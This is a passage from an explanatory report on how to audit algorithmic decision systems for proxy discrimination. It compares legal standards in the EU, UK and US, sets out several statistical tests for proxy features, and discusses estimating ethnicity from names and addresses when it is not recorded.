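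In a memorandum of 29 July 2025, quoted by Hellman, the attorney general, Pam Bondi, told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting are unlawful if they are meant to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. Under this motive-based definition, a university that favours poor districts to increase racial diversity comes under suspicion, but a model that flags a minority six times as often as the majority does not if nobody intended the disparity. Hellman notes that lawyers disagree on whether the Constitution allows neutral criteria chosen to increase diversity.

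### One feature under three legal systems

The table shows how these rules apply to the surname check if the protected characteristic is ethnicity and a public benefit office runs it.

| What the office does | EU | UK | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its trained model learns to flag varying spellings | Indirect discrimination unless appropriate and necessary | The same, and the office must look for bias beforehand | Little risk without intent |
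| A manager adopts the rule to reach one group | Direct discrimination, with no justification available | Probably direct discrimination | Intentional discrimination |
| It drops the feature to spare that group needless checks | Generally lawful | Generally lawful, and in line with the equality duty | Open to challenge under the 2025 memorandum |

The answer in the last row for the United States is uncertain. An office that dropped the spelling because it predicted nothing useful would have a neutral reason, but the decision would be easier to challenge if its only purpose was to change the ethnic mix of the people flagged.

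European legal systems also differ from each other in how they treat citizenship. The EU's race directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, so a foreign passport is not in itself evidence of ethnic origin under it, though other EU rules protect citizens of member states. British law counts nationality as part of race, so a British benefit office that used citizenship to choose whom to investigate would be discriminating directly, unless other legislation authorised it.

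This makes the undisclosed features of the British model for Universal Credit advances legally important. The Department for Work and Pensions has admitted that the model's results differ by nationality. If nationality is one of the features and counts against a claimant, the department would need legislation authorising its use. If the disparity comes from other features, the department only has to show that they are a proportionate way to find fraud.

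## How can an auditor test whether a feature is a proxy?

Lawyers and philosophers define proxies differently, and auditors also use different tests for them, so one test can class a feature as a proxy when another does not. An auditor can measure how closely a feature tracks group membership, or check whether it still predicts the outcome among members of the same group. An auditor can also look for a part of the model that both tracks the group and affects decisions, or for the value of a feature that points most strongly to one group. All of these tests require the auditor to know each person's group, but the auditor may have only an estimate.

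An auditor can compare the tests using the example of the 1,000 claimants. Surname spelling varies between registers for 120 of the 200 members of group B and 80 of the 800 members of group A. Recorded errors are three times as common in group B as in group A, but within each group they are equally common whether or not the spelling varies.

### Association between feature and group

The most familiar measure of association is correlation. Let *x* be 1 if a claimant's spelling varies and 0 if it doesn't, and let *g* be 1 for group B and 0 for group A. Then

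*r* = cov(*x*, *g*) / (sd(*x*) × sd(*g*)),

where cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. Here the covariance is 0.08 and both standard deviations are 0.4, so the correlation is 0.5.

A feature can reveal a group without a straight-line relationship. If members of a minority mostly live 2 to 5 km from their parents, and everyone else lives either closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and group may be close to zero. Mutual information does not have this weakness. Its formula is

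*I*(*x*; *g*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *g*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *g*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*g*))],

where the sum runs over every combination of feature value and group, and *p* is the share of people with that value, group or combination. The result is the average number of bits by which the feature reduces uncertainty about a person's group. For the claimants, this uncertainty is 0.72 bits and the spelling removes 0.15, or about a fifth.

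An auditor can also try to predict the group from the feature and calculate the AUC, the probability that a random member of B ranks above a random member of A, with ties counting as half. For a yes-or-no feature,

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of B with the feature − share of A with the feature).

The spelling therefore has an AUC of 0.75.

American lenders commonly use tests of this kind. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, but did not identify the lenders or disclose their models. Reviewers typically first consider whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then check whether it correlates strongly with a protected characteristic. Many institutions sort features into a green list, a yellow list for further analysis and a red list of prohibited features. But regulators have set no cutoff,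 and one lawyer complained that there were still "no metrics". Lenders tested mostly for race and sex, although the law also covers other characteristics.

Measures of association average over everyone, so they can miss a feature that fully reveals the group of a few people. If ten of the 1,000 claimants share a surname and all ten belong to B, the surname identifies each of them as a member of B. But its correlation with the group is only 0.2, its AUC is 0.525 and it removes only 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the group. By all three measures, the surname appears much less harmful than the spelling.

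Association tests also flag features that most people consider legitimate. Credit scores, for example, differ between ethnic groups, but American lenders and regulators accept them. An association does not show why a feature predicts the outcome, or whether the model uses it.

### The conditional test

Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wanted to know whether credit scores predict repayment in their own right or merely identify groups that repay less often. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?*, were concerned with variables that predict nothing within any demographic group and work only as a surrogate for membership. To find such variables, an auditor can examine one group at a time or add group membership to the regression:

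*y* = *a* + *φx* + noise

*y* = *a*′ + *φ*′*x* + *κg* + noise

Here *y* is the recorded outcome. If *φ* is clearly different from zero but *φ*′ is not, the feature predicted the outcome only through the group. The difference, *φ* − *φ*′, is the product *cd* in the omitted-variable formula. For the spelling, *φ* is 5 percentage points and *φ*′ is zero, so it fails the test.

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) looked for what it called "differential effects" on particular groups. Avery and colleagues combined a nationally representative sample of credit records with demographic data, much of it from the Social Security Administration. They found no such effect by ethnicity or sex, but they did find a limited one by age: variables about a person's credit history lowered older people's scores and raised younger people's. A credit score can differ greatly between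 groups and still pass the conditional test, as long as it also predicts repayment within each group.

The result is less clear when a feature is partly relevant. In the version of the example where varying spelling itself causes errors, the spelling coefficient falls from 9 points to 4 when the auditor adds the group. The Federal Reserve's definition covers only variables that derive their predictive power "solely" from group membership, so the spelling would not count as a proxy. Upstart measures each variable's association with default or early repayment, first among all applicants and then within a demographic group. It considers a variable risky if most of its predictive power disappears in the second measurement. The spelling loses 56% of its coefficient, so it might well fail that test.

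Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, use a stricter rule. A feature fails if its coefficient changes by more than 10% and the change is statistically significant. They chose the 10% themselves and say auditors should set such a threshold before looking at the data. They also use the price a company quotes, rather than the customer's record, as the outcome, so an auditor can test a pricing system from the outside, without data on who later made a claim.

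They applied this to 31,382 car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, whose pricing systems are undisclosed. The suspected proxy was the average cost of claims in each area, and the protected characteristic was whether at least half of a ZIP code's residents were not white. Because *φ* and *φ*′ are estimated from the same prices, they rise and fall together, so their difference is much more precise than the usual significance test implies, which treats them as independent. The correct formula reduced the standard error by 92% on average. With it, the change in the coefficient was significant for all 34 companies, compared with none under the usual formula, and 16 also exceeded the 10% threshold. The largest change was 22%, at Farmers Automobile.

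These results are better evidence about the statistical method than about the insurers. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a Toyota Camry, and the data described neighbourhoods rather than individuals. The average cost of claims is also obviously relevant to insurance, and its coefficient could have changed because the regression left out another legitimate factor that differs between white and minority areas.

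The conditional test depends on the recorded outcomes. As in the earlier example of a feedback loop, checks prompted by the spelling can make the spelling seem to predict errors even within group A. After one round of these checks, the spelling's coefficient falls only from 9 points to 6 when the auditor controls for group, so a feature that was useless at the start would pass the Federal Reserve's version of the test.

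Small samples can also make the test inconclusive. With 1,000 files, *φ*′ has a standard error of between 2.5 and 3 points, so an auditor who estimated it at 4 points could not tell whether the spelling predicts errors in its own right. For a hand-written rule, there may be no reliable outcome data at all. Even the random samples at DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, contained too few cases of misuse to test its features separately within each group.

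The Federal Reserve's study used linear models, in which a coefficient is a natural measure of how much a variable contributes. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) point out in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that researchers disagree about how to measure this in a complex model. They might change the feature and see how far the output moves, or retrain the model without it and see how much accuracy falls. If two features carry the same information, the output can depend heavily on one of them even though retraining without it would barely reduce accuracy.

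### Proxies inside the model

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) look for a part of the model that is both closely associated with the group and influential on the output. They call this proxy use. Both conditions are needed because a feature may reveal someone's group without affecting the decision, or affect the decision for reasons unrelated to the group.

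One example involves a bank and four ZIP codes, two mostly Black and two mostly white. If the bank refuses applicants from the two mostly Black ZIP codes, it uses ZIP code as a proxy for race. If it instead accepts applicants from one mostly Black and one mostly white ZIP code, perhaps because both are suburban, and refuses those from the other two, it still uses ZIP code, but not as a proxy for race. An association test on ZIP code gives the same result in both cases.

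A bank could hide its use of ZIP codes as a proxy for race. In white areas, it accepts applicants who are very interested in a loan and refuses the rest, while in Black areas it does the opposite. If half the applicants of each race are very interested, the bank accepts 50% of both groups, so an auditor who compares acceptance rates finds no difference. Yet among the applicants who are very interested, only the white ones get loans. To find the proxy, the auditor has to examine the step in the program that separates the ZIP codes.

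Suppose that *P* is the result of such a step. Datta and colleagues measure its association with the group as

association = 1 − [*H*(*P* | *g*) + *H*(*g* | *P*)] / *H*(*P*, *g*),

where *H*(*P* | *g*) is the uncertainty about *P* that remains once the group is known, *H*(*g* | *P*) is the reverse, and *H*(*P*, *g*) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is the probability that a person's outcome would change if the program replaced that person's value of *P* with the value of someone chosen at random.

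The algorithm, ProxyDetect, works through the program's text as follows:

1. Pick an expression in the program, such as a single question in a decision tree or a whole branch.
2. Split the program into that expression and everything else.
3. Calculate the expression's influence on the output and its association with the group.
4. Report the expression if both exceed the auditor's thresholds.
5. Repeat until no expressions remain.

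A person then decides whether each reported use is acceptable. In an experiment with credit data from 125 people in Japan, a decision tree trained without sex as a feature first split applicants by whether they were jobless. This split was more closely associated with sex (0.020) than the tree's final decision was (0.005), but a bank could argue that joblessness matters for repayment. The algorithm can also analyse rules written by people. Datta and colleagues used it on the promotion policy of the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut. The separate decisions on lieutenants and captains were more closely associated with race (0.051 and 0.060) than the policy as a whole was (0.044).

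In the benefit office, the spelling check has an association of 0.12 with the group. Its influence is 0.32, because two randomly chosen claimants get different results from the check 32% of the time. Whether this counts as proxy use depends on the thresholds for association and influence.

The method requires access to the program itself, and the number of expressions can become unmanageable in large models. Datta and colleagues also prove that a definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs cannot meet four reasonable conditions at once. For instance, the definition must cover direct use of the protected characteristic and use of a perfect substitute, but must exclude models whose inputs are unrelated to the characteristic. Their definition therefore also depends on how the program is written. As a result, two programs that treat everyone identically can get different results,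 and a programmer could rewrite the code to evade the test.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the method to linear models, which simply add up weighted features. If the model's prediction is *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *βₙxₙ*, then any sum of the form

*P* = *α*₁*β*₁*x*₁ + … + *αₙβₙxₙ*, with every *α* between 0 and 1,

counts as a part of the model. The association is the squared correlation between *P* and the group, and the influence is the variance of *P* divided by the variance of the prediction. Allowing fractions matters because all of one term and half of another may track the group better than either term does alone.

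Infinitely many parts of a model could be proxies, but a computer can find the most influential one using geometry. Each variable is treated as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, and a smaller angle between two arrows means a stronger correlation. The possible parts fill a box, and those associated strongly enough with the group lie within a certain angle of the group's arrow or its opposite. The algorithm searches that region for the longest arrow, which represents the most influential part. The exact problem can be hard to solve, so Yeom and colleagues also use an approximation that takes less than a second. If it finds no proxy, there is none, but the auditor has to check any proxy it does find because it overestimates influence.

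"Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models" describes a test that looks for parts of a model that are both associated with race and influential on its output. The paper applies the test to Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police model that scores people's risk of involvement in a shooting. Because the model wasn't directly accessible, the paper uses a linear regression with the same eight features to imitate its scores. The regression explained about 80% of the variation in the scores. Parts of it with an association with race above 0.05 had an influence of less than 0.01. Much of the association came from gang membership, which may be a legitimate predictor of shootings. These results apply only to the imitation, and the 20% of variation it didn't explain could still involve a proxy.

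Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05 in practice. An association of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. The spelling is the only feature in the benefit office's linear model, so its influence is 1. Its association is 0.25, so it clearly fails the test on both measures.

### The most revealing value

Sharma's distributional proxy test avoids the weakness of averages by looking for the value or range of a feature in which the group is most concentrated. The feature fails if

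max *P*(*g* = 1 | *x* in *R*) ≥ *T*,

where *R* is any value or range and *T* is a threshold. Sharma works for Upstart, which arranges loans, funded the research, has a commercial interest in the method and has applied for patents on it.

For a categorical feature, the auditor calculates the group's share of the people with each value. For a numerical feature such as distance, the auditor first divides people into equal-sized bands. Narrower bands reveal smaller ranges where the group is concentrated, but they also produce more false alarms, because the highest of many noisy shares tends to be too high. Sharma therefore recommends comparing a cautious lower estimate of the share with the threshold.

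A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. If the group had to make up 95% of the people with a certain value, a group that was half the population would need a Bayes factor of 19. A group that was 3% of the population would need a Bayes factor of 614, and one that was 80% would need only 4.75. Sharma fixes the Bayes factor, *B*, instead. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone with the feature belongs to the group equal *B* times the odds for the whole population, π / (1 − π), where π is the group's base rate. Converting these odds into a share gives

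*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π).

For group B, π is 0.2. Requiring a Bayes factor of 19 sets the threshold at 83%, and requiring 3 sets it at 43%. Members of B make up 60% of the people whose spelling varies, so the spelling passes at 19 and fails at 3. The result therefore depends on the Bayes factor the auditor chooses to require, and it changes at 6, the spelling's own Bayes factor.

Sharma compared the test with measures of association on 10,000 synthetic records, with a group that made up a fifth of the population. One feature rose steadily with group membership, another concentrated the group in a narrow band in the middle of its range, and a third had a revealing value that only 1% of people shared. The table shows the average results when each feature's most revealing band or value had a Bayes factor of 40.

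| Feature | Highest share of group members | Correlation | Mutual information | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.263 | 0.94 |
| Narrow band | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.126 | 0.52 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.012 | 0.51 |

Correlation and AUC almost completely missed the narrow band. Mutual information detected it but was close to zero for the rare value. The distributional test gave similar results for all three, partly because Sharma defined each feature's strength by its Bayes factor, which the test measures. The test would tend to miss features that only just qualify, because when the true Bayes factor was exactly 19, its average results were between 0.74 and 0.81, below the threshold of 0.83.

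The next table shows some results for the Adult census data at a required Bayes factor of 19. The Bayes factors are cautious estimates.

| Value | Group | People with the value | Group's share | Threshold | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | Men | 19,716 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 2,502 |
| Married, living with a civilian spouse | Men | 22,379 | 88.9% | 97.5% | 3.8 |
| Wife | Women | 2,331 | 99.9% | 90.4% | 667 |
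| Works in a private household | Women | 242 | 94.2% | 90.4% | 21 |
| Born in the Philippines | Asian or Pacific Islander | 295 | 94.6% | 37.9% | 362 |
| Born in Japan | Asian or Pacific Islander | 92 | 57.6% | 37.9% | 30 |
| Born in the Dominican Republic | "Other" | 103 | 20.4% | 13.7% | 20 |

Only the second row passes. Mutual information gives a different ranking. For Asians and Pacific Islanders, birth in the United States scores higher (0.035) than birth in the Philippines (0.019), even though only 1% of the people born in the United States belong to the group. Birth in the United States scores highly because it applies to so many people and makes membership less likely. The distributional test is more useful to an auditor who wants to know who might be singled out, because it shows which values indicate membership in a group.

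The last row shows a drawback of using a Bayes factor. Only a fifth of the people born in the Dominican Republic belong to the group "Other", but the value fails because the group is so rare in the population. No value fails for White people, who make up 85.5% of the data, because they would have to make up 99.1% of the people with that value.

Very rare values are also a problem for this test. Sharma left out values with fewer than 30 records, including birth in Cambodia and birth in Laos, although even a cautious estimate put both above the threshold for Asians and Pacific Islanders. Many surnames are just as rare in a benefit office's files, so the office would have to group them, for example by language of origin, before testing.

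In Sharma's second data set, on incomes in California, the test result depends heavily on the required Bayes factor. People without a high-school diploma were more likely than others to belong to the census category "some other race", with a Bayes factor of 3.2. Education therefore fails the test at the threshold of 3 that Sharma used in this case, but it would have passed easily at a threshold of 19.

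The Dutch student grants are a harder case. In 2014, studying at the lowest vocational levels had a Bayes factor of 6.1 as a sign of a non-European background, and living less than a kilometre from one's parents had a Bayes factor of at most 2.8. With a threshold of 3, only the type of education counts as a proxy, and with a threshold of 19, neither feature does. Yet both contributed to the gap in high-risk scores. A feature with a moderate Bayes factor can do a lot of harm if a rule gives it enough weight, and the distributional test doesn't measure that weight.

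### Why the tests disagree

The tests disagree about the spelling because they rest on different definitions of a proxy.

| Test | Result for the spelling | Does it fail? | Definition of a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Correlation 0.5, AUC 0.75 | No agreed cutoff | A feature that reveals the group on average |
| Conditional | Coefficient falls from 5 points to 0 | Yes | A feature that predicts the outcome only through the group |
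| Proxy use (linear model) | Association 0.25, influence 1 | Yes, with thresholds of 0.05 | A part of the model that tracks the group and affects the output |
| Distributional | 60% belong to group B | Yes at *B* = 3, no at *B* = 19 | A feature with a value that strongly concentrates the group |

Only the conditional test distinguishes a feature that helps find errors from one that merely identifies group B. In another version of the example, the feature is irregular pay, which causes errors. Irregular pay is as common in each group as the varying spelling, so it gets the same results for association and in the distributional test. It also gets the same result for proxy use in a model that uses no other feature. But people with irregular pay have an error rate 20 percentage points higher than everyone else, and this gap stays the same when the auditor controls for group.

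An auditor who accepts Prince and Schwarcz's definition has a strong reason to rely on the conditional test. Sharma objects that the test can classify the same feature differently depending on the outcome being predicted. A spelling could count as a proxy in a model that predicts claim errors but not in one that predicts undelivered letters, even though it reveals group membership equally well in both. This helps when judging a particular decision, because a feature can be relevant to one purpose and irrelevant to another, but it is a drawback for a company that wants to review a feature once and use it in many models.

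The conditional test can also clear a feature that reveals the group almost perfectly, as long as the feature predicts a little within each group. This is the basis of Hellman's objection about ZIP codes. A sensible audit would therefore use the distributional test to find values that reveal the group, the conditional test to see whether they predict anything else, and the proxy-use test to check whether the model depends on them. If the outcomes are biased, the conditional test's result deserves little weight.

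### Proxies made of several features

In the earlier version of the example with a second custom, the model flags the 80 people who have both customs, 72 of whom (90%) belong to group B. Each custom has a Bayes factor of 6, below the distributional test's threshold of 19, so an auditor who tested each feature separately would have approved the model. But the combination fails the test, because its Bayes factor is 36 and group B's share of 90% is above the corresponding threshold of 83%.

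The auditor could test every pair of features as if it were one feature, but Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 features, which make 49,455 pairs and more than five million sets of three. Thousands of these combinations could fail by chance, and many would apply to too few people to test.

For linear models, the algorithm by Yeom and colleagues can find proxies without testing combinations of features one by one. They trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 social and economic features, none of which directly measured race. The single feature most closely associated with a community's racial make-up had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it, while a combination of 58 features reached 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34. In more complex programs, ProxyDetect finds a combination only if it appears as an expression in the code, and can miss many weak proxies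 that matter together.

A more general approach is to train a second model to predict the group from all the features at once. Kumar and colleagues cite research by Talia Gillis, who did this with the data that American mortgage lenders must report and found that the combined data predicted race better than ZIP code did. But Datta and colleagues point out that almost any protected characteristic becomes predictable with enough features, so banning data sets that reveal one would rule out most trained models. A successful prediction shows only that the features contain information about the group, and the model under audit might not use it.

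Gillis concludes that regulators should examine a model's outcomes instead of hunting for individual proxies. This works well in the office with two customs, where an auditor can discover without a list of proxies that the model flags 36% of the blameless members of group B and 1% of those in group A. But an auditor of the bank that reversed its rule in Black neighbourhoods would learn nothing from acceptance rates without also knowing which applicants really wanted a loan.

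## How can an audit be done when nobody's ethnicity is recorded?

Most organisations don't record people's ethnicity or religion. The benefit office in the example left ethnicity out of its files to avoid discriminating, which now prevents it from checking whether it does. An auditor can estimate each person's group from their name and address, ask a statistics office for totals, or search the data for clusters of people who are flagged unusually often.

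### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, as Holstege and colleagues point out, so an office can usually test for differences in either with the data it already has. People can explicitly consent to the use of their sensitive data, but a claimant who depends on the office may not feel free to refuse, and those who agree may differ from those who don't.

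American lenders face a similar conflict. The law forbids them to discriminate by ethnicity but generally also forbids them to ask about it (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). The exception is mortgages, for which lenders must record it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed only providers (the developers) of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, so an agency that used such a system but hadn't developed it could not. An amendment widened this permission on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new Article 4a, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. The preamble gives the example of risk-scoring tools for permits and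 licences, which can shut groups out of public services.

The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
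- No other party receives or can see the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The wider exception gives permission but does not require anyone to test for bias. Developers of high-risk systems must do so, but the amendment postponed that duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the systems relevant here. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest.

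Even with the exception, an office that never asked about ethnicity has no ethnicity data to analyse. Article 4a doesn't specify whether an outside auditor hired by the office counts as another party. The exception may not cover a hand-written formula such as the Dutch student-grant score, because the AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

The rules could change again. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended limiting such processing clearly and to what is strictly necessary, National Law Review reports. A briefing by the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) describes a linked proposal, the Data Omnibus, that would amend the EU's privacy and data protection laws.

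### Estimating ethnicity from a name and address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a fixed formula that draws on census tables and involves no training. For two groups, the chance that someone with surname *s* who lives in area *z* belongs to B is

*P*(B | *s*, *z*) = *P*(B | *s*) *P*(*z* | B) / [*P*(B | *s*) *P*(*z* | B) + *P*(A | *s*) *P*(*z* | A)].

Here *P*(B | *s*) is the share of people with the surname who belong to B, and *P*(*z* | B) is the share of all B's members who live in the area. Suppose that 60% of the people with a surname belong to B, and that the area holds 0.1% of all B and 0.3% of all A. The formula gives

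0.6 × 0.001 / (0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.003) = 0.0006 / 0.0018 = 33%.

The surname alone suggests that the person belongs to B, but adding the address makes A more likely. An extended version, BIFSG, also uses the first name. If this person's first name were six times as common in B as in A, the estimated probability of B would rise to 75%.

BISG assumes that within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Xin and colleagues note that relatives who share a surname and live near one another break this assumption, so a family custom can distort the audit as well as the model. BISG also needs a source for *P*(B | *s*). The US Census Bureau publishes surname tables, but *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that they omit many minority surnames because these are rare. France and Germany don't collect ethnicity data, so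 they have no such tables.

American regulators used such estimates in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, and in several later cases. Critics questioned whether estimates could support actions with such serious consequences, but Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers provide for the same approach.

### For whom the estimates fail

*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) checked BIFSG against the voter files of six US states, where more than 38 million registered voters had stated their ethnicity. The table shows how many of them BIFSG classified correctly.

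| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Much of the gap between Asian women and men comes from marriage. When a woman takes the surname of a husband from another ethnic group, the formula is more likely to place her in his group. Dasanaike compared the old and new surnames of women in North Carolina who had changed theirs. Among Hispanic women who shared a surname with a partner from another group, BIFSG correctly classified 10.9% using the new surname and 50.6% using the old one. For women with a partner from their own group, the old surname was no better than the new one, which is good evidence that the married name causes the errors.

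These errors don't average out if the misclassified women also get different results from the system. Let *m* be the share of a group's women who have the surname of a husband from another group, and let *p*₁ be their average estimated chance of belonging to their own group. Let *p*₀ be the average for the group's other women, and δ the other women's flag rate minus that of the women with such surnames. If women from outside the group are ignored, the estimated flag rate is wrong by

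*m*(1 − *m*)(*p*₀ − *p*₁)δ / [*mp*₁ + (1 − *m*)*p*₀].

In Dasanaike's data, *m* is 13.1% for Asian women. If, to use invented values, *p*₁ is 0.15, *p*₀ is 0.6, and the flag rate is 5% for that 13.1% and 15% for the rest, the auditor would estimate a flag rate of 14.6% for Asian women when the true rate is 13.7%.

Using maiden names removes much of this error, but only where records contain them. It also wouldn't help in Lebanon, where wives keep their surnames but register to vote in their husband's locality, so the error comes from the address instead.

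Other classifiers learn from example names. Hafner, Peifer and Hafner (2023), in *Equal accuracy for Andrew and Abubakar*, tested three of them on people from Britain's register of company officers, with equal numbers from each group. The percentages show what share of a group each classifier identified correctly.

| Classifier | Trained on | Recognised well | Recognised poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
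| EthnicityEstimator | UK census | Chinese 95%, Pakistani 80% | African 37%, Caribbean 16% |
| NamePrism | Emails and Twitter | East and South Asian 90%, Anglo-American 80% | African 38% |
| Ethnicolr | Wikipedia | Japanese 85%, Anglo-American 64% | African 33%, Germanic 18% |

The classifiers do best where a group's names are distinctive and widely shared. Nearly 40% of Vietnamese people have the surname Nguyễn, for example, while many Caribbean people have English names, which makes them harder to classify. The register lists nationality rather than ethnicity, so this test counted a British citizen of Nigerian descent as British. The results may therefore not hold for minorities born in Britain.

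A name classifier can also assign people to a small group they don't belong to. In a test with nine groups of equal size, 83% of the people NamePrism classified as African really were African. If Africans were 2% of the population and the error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 44%.

The classifiers recognised men better than women in over two-thirds of the categories. NamePrism recognised 79% of Arab men and 63% of Arab women. One possible cause is that most Twitter users are men, so the classifier had fewer women's names to learn from. Hafner and colleagues suggest that married names contribute to the gap, but that is less likely for Arab women, who keep their own names in most Arab countries.

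Large language models identify people's backgrounds from names more accurately than conventional models do, at least for nationality. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, used 75,345 names from 99 nationalities, written in Latin letters. The best of six conventional models, trained on most of these names, got 48% of the test names right. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, got 78% when told to check its first answer. It had no special training for the task, but the names come from a public data set that may have been in its training data, so memorization could explain part of its lead. Its accuracy was 81% for the most common third of nationalities and 73% for the rarest third.

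According to the published counts, when the language model named the wrong nationality, it still chose the right region 43% of the time, compared with 41% for the conventional model Inoshita examined. These figures don't support Inoshita's argument that the language model's mistakes were also less serious because it usually got the region right.

A guess that is wrong about someone's nationality can still be right about their ethnicity. The language model classified Santokh Singh Matharu, a Kenyan, as Indian, which is probably what an auditor looking for discrimination against people of Indian descent would want. But it also classified Francis Zé, a Cameroonian, as French, so a French audit would count an African as part of the majority.

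### How errors hide or exaggerate a gap

Even a fairly accurate ethnicity classifier can greatly understate a disparity. In the example of 1,000 claimants, the model flags 60% of the 200 people in B and 10% of the 800 in A. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 70% of B and 95% of A, and its mistakes are unrelated to who gets flagged. It classifies 90% of the claimants correctly. But the group it assigns to B contains 140 members of B and 40 of A, and the model flags 49% of that group. The model flags 14% of the people assigned to A, so the measured gap is 35 points instead of 50. Xin and colleagues prove the general result for regressions, where the coefficient for each estimated group is a weighted mixture of the true groups' coefficients.

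When the mistakes are related to the flags, the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose the auditor's only information about names is whether a claimant's spelling varies between registers. A claimant whose spelling varies has a 60% chance of belonging to B, and one whose spelling doesn't vary has a 10% chance. The auditor examines two trained models from the earlier examples. One flags people whose spelling varies, and the other flags people with irregular pay, which is unrelated to spelling within each group. Each model flags 60% of B and 10% of A.

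| Method | Measured gap, spelling model | Measured gap, pay model |
|---|---|---|
| True group membership | 50 points | 50 points |
| Cutoff: anyone above 50% counts as B | 100 points | 25 points |
| Weighting: a 60% chance counts as 0.6 of a member | 50 points | 12.5 points |
| Assume names matter only through the group | Impossible | 50 points |

With a cutoff, everyone whose spelling varies counts as B and everyone else as A, so the spelling model seems to flag all of B and none of A. Weighting measures this model's disparity correctly but misses three-quarters of the pay model's. This fits *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), which shows that standard BISG estimates are biased unless the outcome is unrelated to ethnicity among people with the same surname, address and other recorded data. Only the spelling model meets this condition, because it uses nothing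 but the spelling.

The last row uses the assumption behind BIRDiE, a newer method, that the outcome is unrelated to surname among people of the same ethnicity and area. The pay model flags 40% of people whose spelling varies and 15% of the rest. If *b* and *a* are the flag rates for B and A, then 0.6*b* + 0.4*a* = 40% and 0.1*b* + 0.9*a* = 15%, which gives the correct rates of 60% and 10%. For the spelling model, the same calculation gives 180% for B and −20% for A. BIRDiE keeps its estimates between 0 and 100%, but they would still be wrong. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a system uses names before choosing a method, and this is difficult to find out if the system is undisclosed.

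Studies of real lending data have found errors in both directions. According to Xin and colleagues, two mortgage studies found that BISG overstated disparities, while other research on loans found that estimated ethnicity understated them. *STRATA* (2025) cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured approval gap by up to 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that when an auditor uses a cutoff, where it is set affects even whether the disparity is overstated or understated.

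### Judging people by their names to find out whether others do

An auditor who estimates ethnicity from names relies on the same link between name and ethnicity that makes names troubling as a feature. Hafner and colleagues, who support the use of name classifiers, accept that assigning people an ethnicity they don't identify with can offend them. They also warn that such categories can make ethnicity seem like a fixed trait, and that officials have used them to entrench inequality since colonial times. A file of estimated ethnicities could also help someone who wanted to discriminate.

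They reply that inequality is hard to fight if nobody can measure it, and that researchers should use classifiers only for totals. EthnicityEstimator enforces this by requiring at least 100 names at a time and returning only the overall distribution. This answers the moral objection well, because the auditor's estimate isn't used to decide anything about an individual, whereas a fraud model's score can lead to an inspector visiting someone's home.

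An audit that estimates ethnicity from names misses people with a minority background and a majority name, whom the system may still harm through their address or family size. But if the system reacts to names themselves, the people at risk are those with recognisably minority names, and a name-based estimate is well suited to finding them.

European auditors may need legal permission even to estimate people's ethnicity. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that data is sensitive if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a file of estimated ethnicities is probably sensitive.

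### Totals from a statistics office

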